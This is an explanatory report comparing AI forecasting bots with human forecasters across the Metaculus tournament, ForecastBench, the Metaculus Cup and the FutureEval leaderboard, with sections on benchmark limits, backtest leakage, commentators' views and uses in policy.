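| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Calculates base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

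The two strongest results among the Fall winners did not appear in Spring. This is a good reason not to build a bot around one season's correlations, although the groups differ, so the comparison isn't an exact replication.

For Spring 2026, Metaculus tested whether 33 features correlated with performance across at most 42 bots. Chance alone would be expected to push one or two features below p = 0.05. Four fell below it: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42), checking similar questions or markets (+0.34), web scraping (+0.33) and hours of development. None remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. With so few bots, a single feature would have needed a correlation of nearly 0.5 to remain significant. The link with GPT-5.4 may be real, since model choice mattered in earlier seasons, but makers who switch to new models quickly may also maintain their bots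 better in general.

Skill is hard to separate from money and effort. In Fall 2025, the winners' bots made an average of about 28 language model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other bots. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of the winners spent $0.50. Yet some top-ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work.

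### What bot makers say

For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 prize-winning bot makers from the Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 seasons of a tournament they don't name. The tournament's prize pool, schedule and two-week side contest match those of the Metaculus tournament, and Wilson works at Metaculus. The interviews show where winners put their effort and what they gave up on, but they can't establish what separates winners from losers because the sample included no unsuccessful makers.

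Several bot makers considered research the main bottleneck. One of the most successful makers described how their bot handled a question about the number of cities on a website. The bot counted 29 dots on a screenshot and saw that the page had last changed in 2022. It then found on LinkedIn that the page's author had changed jobs at about that time, which made an update unlikely, so it gave 29 a probability of 90%. Other bots could not reach data that a person would find easily, because it was in an interactive dashboard or behind a shop's access restrictions. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports similar trouble with some web pages, but also describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

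Bots with more elaborate reasoning often didn't score better. One maker combined 54 forecasts per question, from six bots that each worked through low, middle and high scenarios and then variants of each. Another weighted eight forecasts by the models' stated confidence. Both bots were among the less competitive in the sample, while a bot that used a single model and didn't combine forecasts did reasonably well. A third maker doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed, without a comparable gain in score.

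Makers also had trouble telling whether a change had helped. Only two of those interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues described backtesting, or running a bot on questions whose answers are already known. In a backtest, the bot may find the answer online, and even an archived article can contain later edits. At about $1 per question, a test on 100 questions costs $100, a lot for a hobbyist who might win a few thousand dollars at best. Most makers read their bots' output instead, especially when a forecast looked strange.

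Metaculus optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 to match the Community Prediction. The new prompt matched it better than the old one did, but scored worse in the live Fall 2025 tournament, averaging 2.76 points against the old prompt's 4.71.

### Expensive mistakes

Simple errors can lose a bot as many points as a clever technique gains. The maker of nostreambot traced an 80-point loss on one question to a mix-up of units, and estimated that the bot lost about 150 more by missing ten questions. In Spring 2026, 151 points separated sixth place from eighth.

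Bots also mistake open questions for settled ones. One bot was almost certain that Google's share price would rise above a given level because the price had been above that level before. Another got the current date wrong and treated a day in the coming May as past. Metaculus recommends an explicit check for this mistake, since the resulting forecasts are often close to 0% or 100%, where the scoring rule penalizes errors most.

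Some faults are hard to notice. One bot maker told Dhawka and colleagues about a bug that sometimes replaced part of the prompt with the wrong text. The models' answers were worse but still plausible. Another team had set up email alerts for failures, but its bot sometimes failed to submit a forecast and reported no error.

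## Do other forecasting tests agree, and what do they leave untested?

Three other live tests compare AI forecasts with human ones. In a live test, forecasters submit their probabilities before anyone knows the answers. In two of these tests, the best AI systems matched or beat strong human forecasters. In the third, which uses language models with little scaffolding, the models were still well behind in June 2026.

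| Test | Questions | Human baseline | Scoring | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament | About 100 per season shared with the Pros | Ten Pros, every season | Log score when the question closes | No clear difference (Summer 2026) |
| ForecastBench | 500 Yes-or-No questions per round | 39 superforecasters, in July 2024 | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Likely parity (July 2026) |
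| Metaculus Cup | About 50 per season | Anyone who enters | Peer score over the whole time a question is open | AI systems came first and second (Summer 2026) |
| FutureEval model leaderboard | Most open Metaculus questions | Pros and Community Prediction | Log-based skill score, with GPT-4o at 0 | Best model 19.5, Pros 36.0 (June 2026) |

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and keeps adding new questions to it. Karger, Bastani and colleagues' *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it with 1,000 questions, dozens of language models and several groups of people, including superforecasters. Superforecasters, who were among the most accurate people in earlier forecasting tournaments, are a different group from the Metaculus Pros.

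Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as FRED, Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because many concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly require looking up numbers and working out base rates, which language models do well.

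Superforecasters were still ahead of AI models in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave them an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the one the institute measured would appear by chance 41% of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

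The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on current questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

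Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, responded the following week with *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions and revise their answers, and earlier research found that teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment also doubts that all the market questions require much judgement. For example, climate data can largely answer whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying the market. The prompts included market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

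In *The Copier Line*, the forum user Dominus (2026) tested this last suspicion on 423,396 forecasts. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so it is useful to compare them with someone who just submits the price. Such a copier would have scored 70.9 in August 2026 on the Brier Index, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. On market questions, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the price. But of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had submitted the price unchanged.

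Dominus also shows how indirect the human comparison has become. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 questions from a single round, while some AI systems answered thousands of other questions. The Brier Index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, so the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though their forecasts had not changed.

The Metaculus tournament avoids the two main problems with ForecastBench's human baseline, because the Pros answer the same questions as the bots every season and discuss them as a team. The bots have drawn level with the Pros there too, so an outdated baseline can't fully explain their good results on ForecastBench. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human baseline fresh and quoted its statement that the Pros had led every season by a large margin, but that statement covered the seasons up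 to mid-2025. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026, before Wilson published the much closer Spring result on 2 September.

Good Judgment preferred a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on past US interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. This example is weak evidence for Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, because on the tournament's scale a forecast of 100% scores about 8 points more than 92% if the event happens, and infinitely less if it doesn't.

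### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. Participants get new topical questions each week and compete for $5,000 in prizes per season (Metaculus, 2026). In Spring 2026, people took the first two places and one of Preseen's bots came third. An AI system won for the first time in the summer season, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places.

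The result is impressive, but with only about 50 questions, luck can affect the standings a lot. In the standings of 20 August, which de Neufville reproduces, the bot laertes led the best human by 40 points. A single question can make that much difference, because if an event happens, someone who said 90% throughout scores about 40 points more than someone who said 60%. Only two of the ten best humans of the spring season were in the top ten again at midsummer, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th.

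Early standings can also mislead forecasters. In early 2025, Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup, an earlier version of the contest. Its bots were in 277th and 299th place at the time, and the Pros gave this a 0.7% chance. The bots in the AI tournament gave it 81%, and a Metaculus bot did finish in the top 100. Metaculus explains that the tournament bots hadn't found the current standings and were simply optimistic about AI.

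The Cup also rewards frequent updating, because its scores cover the whole time a question is open. A forecaster who reacts to news within the hour gains on one who checks once a week, and a bot can react that quickly on every question, day and night. Bots don't have this advantage in the bot tournament, where only the forecast at closing time counts. The human competition in the Cup is also smaller than the number of entrants suggests. Of the 1,130 people who entered in Spring 2026, only about 50 answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

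### The model leaderboard

For the FutureEval leaderboard, Metaculus runs its Metac Bots on most of its open questions. It compares models in pairs on the questions both have answered and combines the results into one score, with GPT-4o set to 0. Only forecasts from a model's first year count, which limits the effect of ageing training data.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led the models with 19.5 points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1. The Community Prediction scored 22.4 and the Pros scored 36.0. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap since then.

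The 16.5-point gap and the near-tie in the Spring tournament come from comparisons with different participants. The leaderboard ranks single models with basic scaffolding, while the tournament's bot team combines ten of the best bots, which have better scaffolding and partly cancel out each other's errors. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander estimated the effect of scaffolding alone by adding nine months of model progress to the trend. This put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July 2026, still 5 points behind the Pros.

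### Claims based on past questions

Some researchers have claimed parity with superforecasters or human crowds after testing AI on questions that had already resolved. Such backtests are weaker evidence because the answers can leak to the model. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study in which the Brier scores of models that pretended not to know the outcome differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know.

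One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). But its makers had recalibrated its forecasts and not the crowd's, and without recalibration it scored 0.0999. It also had no advantage on a different set of questions. Metaculus has more confidence in the tests of the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, although its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results.

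In May 2026, Metaculus could still say that claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on past questions. ForecastBench's July result doesn't have this weakness, because the AI systems made their forecasts before the answers were known.

### Limits of the tournament

The tournament tests only short-range forecasts. In Spring 2026, the questions opened between January and April and resolved by the end of May, so no forecast looked more than about five months ahead. Metaculus points out that it can make questions harder by asking about events further in the future. But a ten-year question takes ten years to score, and by then the model that answered it will probably be out of use.

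All the questions are also public, and public information settles them. Companies and governments often want answers to internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time or a new employee will do well. Metaculus found no study that gives bots access to an organisation's private documents and tests them on its internal questions. It thinks bots could do notably worse on these questions because their models were trained mostly on public text.

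The Pros used AI tools, so the tournament doesn't show how bots compare with unaided experts, who would presumably do worse than the Pros. In a study with 991 participants that Metaculus cites, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. For someone choosing between a bot and a human team today, the comparison with AI-assisted experts is more useful, since a real team would have AI tools too.

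The Pros also have more time per question, while the bots forecast later and may have more recent news. It is unclear which advantage is larger.

Rejecting the very worst numeric forecasts probably mattered little for the top ten bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that people can't submit such forecasts either, and that the problem arises especially with weaker models.

Forecasts can gain points without skill by putting spikes on whole numbers. This could matter more, because Metaculus converts the affected questions only when it notices them. If it missed some, the bots' Spring result on numeric questions, their best type, may be slightly inflated. Without any numeric questions, the bot team would have trailed by about 2.8 points instead of 1.25, which is still far better than its 2025 results.

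### Predictions and events

In July 2024, during the first season, Metaculus asked whether a winning bot would beat the Pros' combined forecast in any season before the third quarter of 2025. Its users gave this a 19% chance (Metaculus, *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament beat the*, 2024), and it didn't happen.

In May 2026, Metaculus extended the trend on its model leaderboard in a straight line and projected that models would pass the Pros around June 2027. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 16.5 points behind the Pros. At the trend's rate of 0.9 points per month, closing that gap would take about 18 months from its release.

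When Metaculus published its predicted date, the bot team had already made the Spring forecasts that turned out to be almost as good as the Pros'. This doesn't refute the prediction, which was about single models with a simple prompt, but it does show that such a date is a poor guide to the best systems. Metaculus had warned that better scaffolding could bring the date forward. The Forecasting Research Institute's trend line had put parity on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Its announcement came four months before the November date, well within this interval.

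The Cup also surprised forecasters. According to Alexander, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer season. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

### How commentators reacted

Despite his title, Alexander concluded in July only that the best bots and the best people were too close to tell apart, with the bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and the people slightly ahead elsewhere. He relied partly on a start-up founder's account of using a bot to turn $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that the bot forecasts better than the best humans, because, as Alexander notes, a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes, while a person may need hours for one. By November, he was writing that AI forecasters equal or beat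 top humans on traditional questions.

In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but within a year, in August 2026, he thought they were close. He had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematical problems convinced him that they could. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the success of AI forecasting. Good Judgment has a similar interest in human forecasting.

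In an article that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of humans with simple automated tools. They argue that much of what happens is random and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. Parity is compatible with this view, but a clear lead for the bots would count against it. The Pro team is similar to the human teams they describe, though the tournament covers much more than geopolitics. The bots made no significant progress against the Pro team between Spring and Summer 2026, but two seasons are too few to show whether they have reached a limit or will improve further. Alexander expects the answer to become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

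### What this means for policy

The strongest argument for using AI forecasts in policy is that they are cheap and fast. Alexander paid $8 to ask the start-up FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the question is read. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. At AI prices, an analyst can get a forecast for every minor question in a report and use human experts for the few that matter most.

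Some organisations already use forecasts in this way. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also includes the systems' reasoning, so readers can see why the systems disagree. In AI governance, Google DeepMind has asked human superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models. AI systems could make this kind of exercise routine, but they have little track record on such questions.

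Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and didn't accept the forecasts, because the question is so unlike those the systems have done well on. He admits that this looks bad for someone who wants others to trust AI forecasts. But the tournament gives little reason to trust these numbers. Even among 100 similar questions, a forecaster would expect one event if the chance were 1% and about two if it were 2.2%, a difference that chance could easily hide.

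Policymakers also need conditional forecasts of what will happen if they choose one option or another, but these are easy to misread. In Alexander's example, someone asks whether the Democrats would be more likely to win a US presidential election with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Gavin Newsom as their candidate. A system might give Ocasio-Cortez the better chance because her nomination would suggest an economic crisis, which would hurt the Republicans whoever the Democrats nominated. This forecast could be correct and still be bad advice about whom to nominate. FutureSearch has added a feature for causal questions, but it is hard to test because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the main open problems in the field.

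Metaculus also asks what could go wrong if a society comes to rely on a couple of AI companies for its forecasts. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered its survey for Spring 2026 all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Bots may therefore agree because they share a model and its mistakes. Alexander suggests prediction markets as a check, because a biased system would lose money to a more accurate one. This works only for questions that resolve while the forecast still matters.
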